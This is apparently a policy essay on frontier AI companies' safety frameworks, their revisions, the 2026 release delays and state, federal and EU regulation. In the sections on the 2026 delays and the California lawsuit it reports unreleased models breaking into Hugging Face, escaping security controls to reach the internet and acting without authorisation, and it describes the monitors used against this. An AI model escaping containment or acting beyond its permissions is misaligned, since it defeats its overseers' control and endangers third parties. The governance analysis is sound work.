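DeepSeek's policy lets it require less of its own models when other developers release stronger ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made allowances for rivals' actions in their own policies, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to hold models back until it could protect them adequately. Both companies justified these changes by pointing to what other frontier developers might do, and neither seems to have publicly cited cheap models as the reason for a safety decision. Despite their weaker commitments, both became more cautious in practice later in 2026, delaying training or releases on safety grounds.

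### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of the company's frontier safety framework. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, and it sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

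The April 2025 version has a section on marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what other models have already created. If another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of ability. It set four conditions, which it repeated in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a system, judge that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

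No such acknowledgement is known, so OpenAI has probably not used the clause. But a careless rival can also influence its decisions through the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior OpenAI staff. When the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' safeguards. The four conditions do not apply to this judgement.

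An invented example shows when the clause would matter. Suppose that an attacker has a 2% chance of success with the best open-weight model and a 6% chance with OpenAI's model, if nothing stops them from using it. OpenAI's safeguards turn away nine attackers in ten, who then use the open model. The average chance of success is

0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.4%.

Without the safeguards the chance would be 6%, so dropping them would increase the overall risk. But once an open model also offers a 6% chance, the average is 6% whether or not OpenAI keeps its safeguards. An entrant can therefore weaken the case for a safeguard by releasing an equally dangerous model without safeguards, whatever the model's price. The promise to stay more protective would not help much, because almost any filter is more protective than none.

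The example somewhat overstates the problem, because not every attacker can run an open model, and a company that checks accounts may identify and report some attackers. These are good reasons to keep a safeguard even after an open model has caught up.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably did not meet the clause's conditions. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber ability includes automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but the simulated network in Kimi K3's test had no active defenders. OpenAI has rated its GPT-5.6 Sol as High. If open models continue to trail the leading models by some months, a successor to Kimi K3 could soon meet the conditions.

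### From a pause to a plan

Anthropic's original promise was stricter. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get tougher as models become more capable. Anthropic promised to meet each level in time, which implied that it would pause if it could not. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

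The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as a public promise that the company would not train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

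Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, but it set no conditions as specific as OpenAI's. By April 2025, all three leading developers had said publicly that they could change their own conduct in response to a rival's.

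Some changes had nothing to do with rivals. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do so, and that the greater danger at this level was a jailbreak that many people could use. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, as it first applied ASL-3 later that month.

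Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the implied pause with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The quotation is from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest.

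Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own commitments on dangerous abilities that models may soon have, such as replacing the few experts a well-funded team would need to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak or steal it, which would probably require security near RAND's Level 4. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. The weakening mainly affects future models, because Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against known kinds of weapons whatever its competitors do.

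### The commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models. Anthropic applies this term to a model if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due to automated research.

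| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
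| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table does not cover a competitor with a highly capable model and poor safeguards. One such competitor would release Anthropic from both promises to delay, because Anthropic would no longer be clearly ahead and not all of its competitors would be careful.

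A cheap developer that stays far behind would not have this effect. But Anthropic's promise for when it leads applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" develop a highly capable model, and it does not define "soon". If AT&T is right that open models run six to ten months behind, an ordinary open-model developer might be close enough to cancel the promise.

Anthropic can still pause when none of these commitments requires it. Version 3.1 of its policy made this explicit after readers had found the wording unclear, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also added a procedure for continuing when it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. If it continues partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe how it has pressed for regulation. If this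 is a major reason for continuing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve.

The later revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, the safety assessments it publishes every three to six months. Version 3.4 narrowed the group of employees who must receive those reports unredacted, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

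It also changed how Anthropic recognises automated research. If AI tools greatly sped up the company's work but other causes of progress slowed down, the overall pace could stay the same. Anthropic would then not count the threshold as crossed, because it would have reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. AI could therefore be doing much of the research, with the opportunities for sabotage that this creates, before either promise to delay applied.

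### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's main argument for version 3 is that one company cannot make AI safe alone. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the logic of the race models, and it assumes that rivals would continue and that Anthropic does more good at the frontier than it would by stopping. Outsiders can't easily check either assumption. Anthropic was also acting on a forecast, since it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

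Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement of version 3. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and ended after more powerful models had come out. The federal government had done little about AI safety and was prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher requirements were probably impossible for one company to meet. RAND describes the highest level on its scale for weight security as "currently not possible".

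None of these reasons concerns the price of AI models. Anthropic reported that it had put ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", which suggests that cheap competition had not made them unaffordable. Chinese models may have had an indirect influence, since fear of falling behind China is one reason for politicians to put competitiveness first. But Anthropic does not say so, and that fear is more about the most powerful models than the cheapest ones.

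Critics who accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise can point to the 2024 exception to its pledge, which applied only if another developer had crossed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge without claiming that any company had done this. It could have kept the pledge and waited to see whether it needed the exception.

There is no sign that Anthropic trained or released a model without the safeguards its policy required at the time. It withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. But that is little reassurance to anyone who had relied on the promise, such as a legislator who thought the leading companies would stop on their own.

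Williams and Freund's mixed assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI supports part of this defence, because they found no reduction in existing protections. Anthropic's complaint about the old policy's incentives also has some merit, because even a strict-looking commitment is a poor one if it discourages a company from admitting danger.

The dispute is partly about how tightly a company should bind itself. Supporters of rigid rules expect companies to find excuses for doing whatever is profitable, which a flexible policy makes easier. Opponents usually reply that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for instance, required a full round of tests every three months, and the company later found that this made its teams prioritise frequent tests over good ones. That is a good reason to change a testing schedule, but a weaker reason to drop a pledge to pause,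 which does not go out of date in the same way.

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself, and says that these are not "hard commitments". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached one of them almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The goal was specific and Anthropic had been only moderately confident of reaching it, so meeting it means more than meeting an easy goal would. But Anthropic can choose different goals next year, much as the chemical companies in Responsible Care could choose their own targets.

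### Shorter tests in 2025

A company's conduct can change even when its policy does not, and OpenAI seems to have shortened its testing in 2025. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. People familiar with the matter blamed competition, and the newspaper named Google, Meta and xAI as rivals. This fits the idea that a leading developer has the most to lose from lengthy testing when an equally capable rival could launch first.

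OpenAI's policy update, published a few days later, introduced automated tests that could keep up with a "faster cadence" of releases, alongside slower studies by experts. Automation could explain part of the reduction, because software can repeat a standard test in hours. But automated tests are less likely to find a danger nobody has thought to test for, so outside testers need time.

The 2025 report is the best evidence that competition pushed a leading developer to do less safety work. But it relies on unnamed sources and does not show that OpenAI missed anything dangerous as a result.

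### The delays of 2026

In 2026 the leading companies began to slow down, partly because of outside pressure. In June the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and get approval for each customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The companies then announced several delays of their own.

| Month in 2026 | Company | What it delayed | Reason it gave |
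| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | About two weeks of training, and its largest training run | One model had broken into Hugging Face, and another might have reached the Critical cyber threshold |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model had got past security controls and reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet its safety standard |
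| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, by at least six weeks | It wanted time to improve security and alignment |

The August delay tested OpenAI's 2025 promises. During an evaluation, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Separately, OpenAI found that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework, which required the company to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, had pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards.

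OpenAI paused work on Astra, tightened its monitoring and began to rewrite the framework. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra. This may have been consistent with the promise, but OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards were good enough. It also had to define them when it had a valuable model ready to sell, which made it badly placed to set the standard that the model had to meet.

OpenAI has also published how much computing power its new monitoring uses, which companies rarely do for a safeguard. Its classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. They add about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. OpenAI requires them for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also uses them whenever Astra works with tools.

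A company cutting safety to match DeepSeek's prices would be unlikely to add such a cost to its best model. But these requirements don't cover customers' use of OpenAI's cheaper models, where price competition is strongest.

OpenAI had more demand than it could serve at the time. In September it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company in that position can accept a delay more easily than one that is losing business, so these events are only a mild test of whether OpenAI's standards would survive serious competition from cheaper models.

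Later that month OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Customers would pay for persistence, so the company gave up a selling point, at least for a while. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, which may have made a cautious decision more attractive.

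In November, OpenAI described its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company isolates models during research, tests and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. It wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### Anthropic slows down alone

In June Anthropic argued against pausing on its own. According to Quartz (2026), the company wrote that a pause by one lab would only change who was in the lead, and that a credible slowdown would need several labs in several countries to stop together and check on each other. Five months later Anthropic announced a delay without any such agreement.

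Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a general pause but wrote that the industry needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

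Most open models lag the leading ones by much more than six weeks, so the delay should put Anthropic at little disadvantage against cheap rivals. The disadvantage could be greater against OpenAI, but OpenAI had already slowed its own training. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect it to lose many customers, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

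Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" because job candidates and customers reward good practices, which other companies then copy. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but the November delay is at least a public example.

Some safety advocates remain unconvinced. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its offices to demand a ban on AI that builds its own successors. They object mainly to how fast the most advanced AI is being developed, and a company could speed that up while keeping every filter on its products.

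### Access and inspection

Anthropic still limits its Mythos models to vetted partners, although wider access would bring in more revenue. OpenAI has come closest to linking decisions about access to the spread of AI abilities among developers. In an April 2026 cybersecurity plan, it wrote that advanced cyber ability was "unlikely to remain concentrated within a small number of leading American labs", and it wanted trusted defenders to have good tools before that ability spread. The prospect of capable entrants can therefore lead a company to release a model sooner to some customers, which may improve safety if the company chooses them well.

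In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators with this access could notice a shortened test or an unmonitored model long before the public does. But both companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily and set their scope.

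Neither company has cited the price of rival models as a reason for any of these decisions. This is only weak evidence that price played no part, because a company that loosened a filter to keep customers would have little reason to announce it. Anthropic has promised to track and report noteworthy changes to its protections, generally in its next Risk Report. A looser filter should appear there if Anthropic considers the change noteworthy.

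## Which developers the law reaches

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has broader rules. A leading developer that breaks a published promise may now also be breaking the law. But these laws impose few duties on the developers of cheap Chinese models, and almost none on an American company that downloads one.

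### Whom the rules cover

California's law, SB 53, sets two thresholds (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A model counts as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Its developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Penalties | In force |
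| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two tiers | Similar to California's | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
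| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any developer that puts such a model on the EU market | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations | The duties above, plus risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | The same | The same |
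| China's Interim Measures for generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Lawful training data, content controls and, for services that could sway public opinion, a security assessment and registration | Warnings, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws | 15 August 2023 |

New York first planned to cover only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train, but dropped that condition to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's financial regulator will have broad power to write further rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit of AI developers' safety practices (Dunne, *Divergence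 and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026).

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. Free and open-source models below the threshold are exempt from the documentation duty. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify for this exemption if its licence makes some commercial users pay. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may not qualify, because Moonshot wants a share of what large cloud companies earn from hosting it. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

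China's measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer must filter the chatbot it offers there, but the measures do not require it to build the same protection into weights that foreigners download.

### A Chinese model on American servers

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen to run its customer-service agent, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Suppose Airbnb downloaded the weights and runs them on American servers.

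Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so SB 53's application depends on computing power. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

C = 6ND,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Alibaba reported 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens for the largest open model in its 2025 Qwen3 family, which gives

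6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁴.

That is about half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of California's. Newer models have probably needed more, and the estimate leaves out later stages of training, which California also counts. But with the same amount of data, Alibaba would need a model with about 460 billion active parameters to reach California's threshold. Distillation makes the threshold easier to avoid, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs does not have to count the computing power used to train that model.

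DeepSeek's revenue might also be too low for the main Californian duties to apply. It made 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, which is equivalent to about $116 million a year at seven yuan to the dollar. However, SB 53 adds the revenue of companies under common control. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue counts if he controls both.

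If a future Qwen model passed 10²⁶ operations and Alibaba published its weights, SB 53 would count that as deploying the model and require Alibaba to publish a safety framework and a report on the model's risks. If Alibaba did not comply, only California's Attorney General could sue for the penalty. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue would still have to publish basic facts about such a model and report serious incidents, but the Act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

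Airbnb would have no duties under SB 53 in either case, because it did not train the model. Fine-tuning Qwen on its own customer records would probably not change this, since SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has itself used or intends to use. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as a new developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If European guests use the agent, Airbnb's main duty under the AI Act is to tell them they are talking to a machine. Ordinary consumer law still gives it reason to protect its guests.

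SB 53 requires developers to report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it. But Alibaba cannot see what happens on Airbnb's servers, and Airbnb has no duty to report, so an incident there could go unreported.

Attackers can use the same gap. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy, no company could have blocked the requests.

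### How a promise becomes a floor

California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The Act makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework or to mislead the public about following it. If OpenAI promised a test and then skipped it to launch before Google, it would risk a lawsuit as well as embarrassment. Google could be a little more confident that OpenAI would run the test, and so would have less reason to rush. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

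However, each company decides how strict its own framework is. A large developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it did not require Anthropic to keep the pledge. The Act therefore deters a company from secretly breaking its commitments, but the company can still weaken them if it does so openly.

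The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A company that cares only about money keeps a promise if

C < dF,

where *C* is the cost of keeping it, *d* the chance of being caught and *F* the penalty. If a test delays a launch at a cost of $20 million and the chance of being caught is 50%, California's maximum penalty for one violation gives an expected loss of only $500,000. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum gives $750 million. Bad publicity would add to both figures, and several violations could multiply California's.

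The EU also sets a firmer minimum, because developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks whatever they promise in their own policies. This requirement is closer to the minimum quality standard in economic theory, although the Act leaves much of the detail to the code of practice.

### When users can leave

A stricter rule for incumbents can reduce average safety if it drives enough dangerous use to other products. Suppose that incumbents receive 80% of dangerous requests and stop 90% of them, while entrants receive the rest and stop 50%. Together they stop 82% of dangerous requests. If a new law makes incumbents stop 95%, the total rises to 86% as long as users don't switch products. But if the entrants' share of dangerous requests grows from 20% to more than about 29%, the total falls below 82%.

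SB 53 is unlikely to cause such a shift, because it mainly requires documents and reports that customers never notice. The risk is greater with rules that change what a model will do for its users, such as a required filter that also blocks harmless chemistry questions.

California's legislators left some developers out of the law to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that those companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks one day and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the thresholds by 1 January 2027, and every year after that.

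### Whether regulation protects incumbents

The main economic objection to such laws is that compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. If audits, lawyers and reports cost $10 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $100 million but 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. Different rules in each state add to the burden. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* relays President Trump's argument that 50 sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups.

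Incumbents have sometimes asked for rules that could protect them. OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Getting a licence takes a new company time and money, and an open-weight developer might not qualify if the conditions included monitoring every user.

California's revenue threshold largely resolves the objection for small companies, because they do not have to write a framework. The same $10 million would be 2% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, a real cost but unlikely to put it out of business. But each exemption that protects small competitors also leaves more products outside the rules. Basing duties on a model's dangerous abilities would help, because a small company would have few duties if its model were ordinary and as many as OpenAI if its model were dangerous. Someone would then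 have to test the models of companies that cannot easily pay for testing.

Leading developers do not always want strict rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the main bill in the House and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought it read like a victory for Anthropic's business interests. The draft is evidence against the idea that leading developers will mainly use safety law to burden cheaper rivals, since Anthropic would have been among the companies with the most to gain from a weak law.

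### Proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal proposals on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, which would directly address competition between leading developers. Most of its provisions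 would take effect after 18 months.

These bills would be hard to apply to Chinese developers. American evaluators cannot expect to work inside DeepSeek's offices, and an order blocking a release has little effect once people have downloaded the weights.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Such a law could remove California's minimum requirements without replacing them. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI (2026) asked for mandatory standards and independent audits, and urged senators not to trade strong state laws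 for weaker federal ones.

### American limits on Chinese models

The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American alternatives. In November the Trump administration was considering making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Reuters' sources described the aim as discouraging use without restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Customers would learn where a model came from, but not how well its safeguards work.

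The administration had also examined putting several Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that this would effectively block Americans from accessing their technology without a licence. Z.ai is already on the list, yet its model weights remain public, which casts doubt on that claim. The list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, and a person can download a free model without supplying anything.

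The House committees found that companies' use of Chinese models was widespread and hard to track. Their investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They noted that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars of computing power. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little to prevent this, because the ban would mostly affect legitimate customers and attackers could still get the weights.

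### Agreements without penalties

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement, promising independent audits and strong internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. All six companies are American, so the agreement puts no pressure on DeepSeek or Moonshot.

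The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, is more international. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Stanciuc notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the declaration sets no shared risk limits.

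Hugging Face, which did sign, could be useful because many people download Chinese models from its platform. But without an agreed limit, it would not have to remove a model, no matter how dangerous the model was.

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53. Its most important case against an AI developer is the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and have no threshold for computing power. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, and missed signs that they had escaped. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer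 hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

The lawsuit shows that a state can act against a leading developer without a special AI law. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 works, since a court may never have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. Developers with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

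California law would require Alibaba to have a safety framework for a large enough model, but the state might not be able to discover a violation, sue a company in Hangzhou and collect the penalty. OpenAI is much easier to investigate because its headquarters are in San Francisco. American e-cigarette law also covers every seller, yet most e-cigarette spending still goes to unauthorised products.
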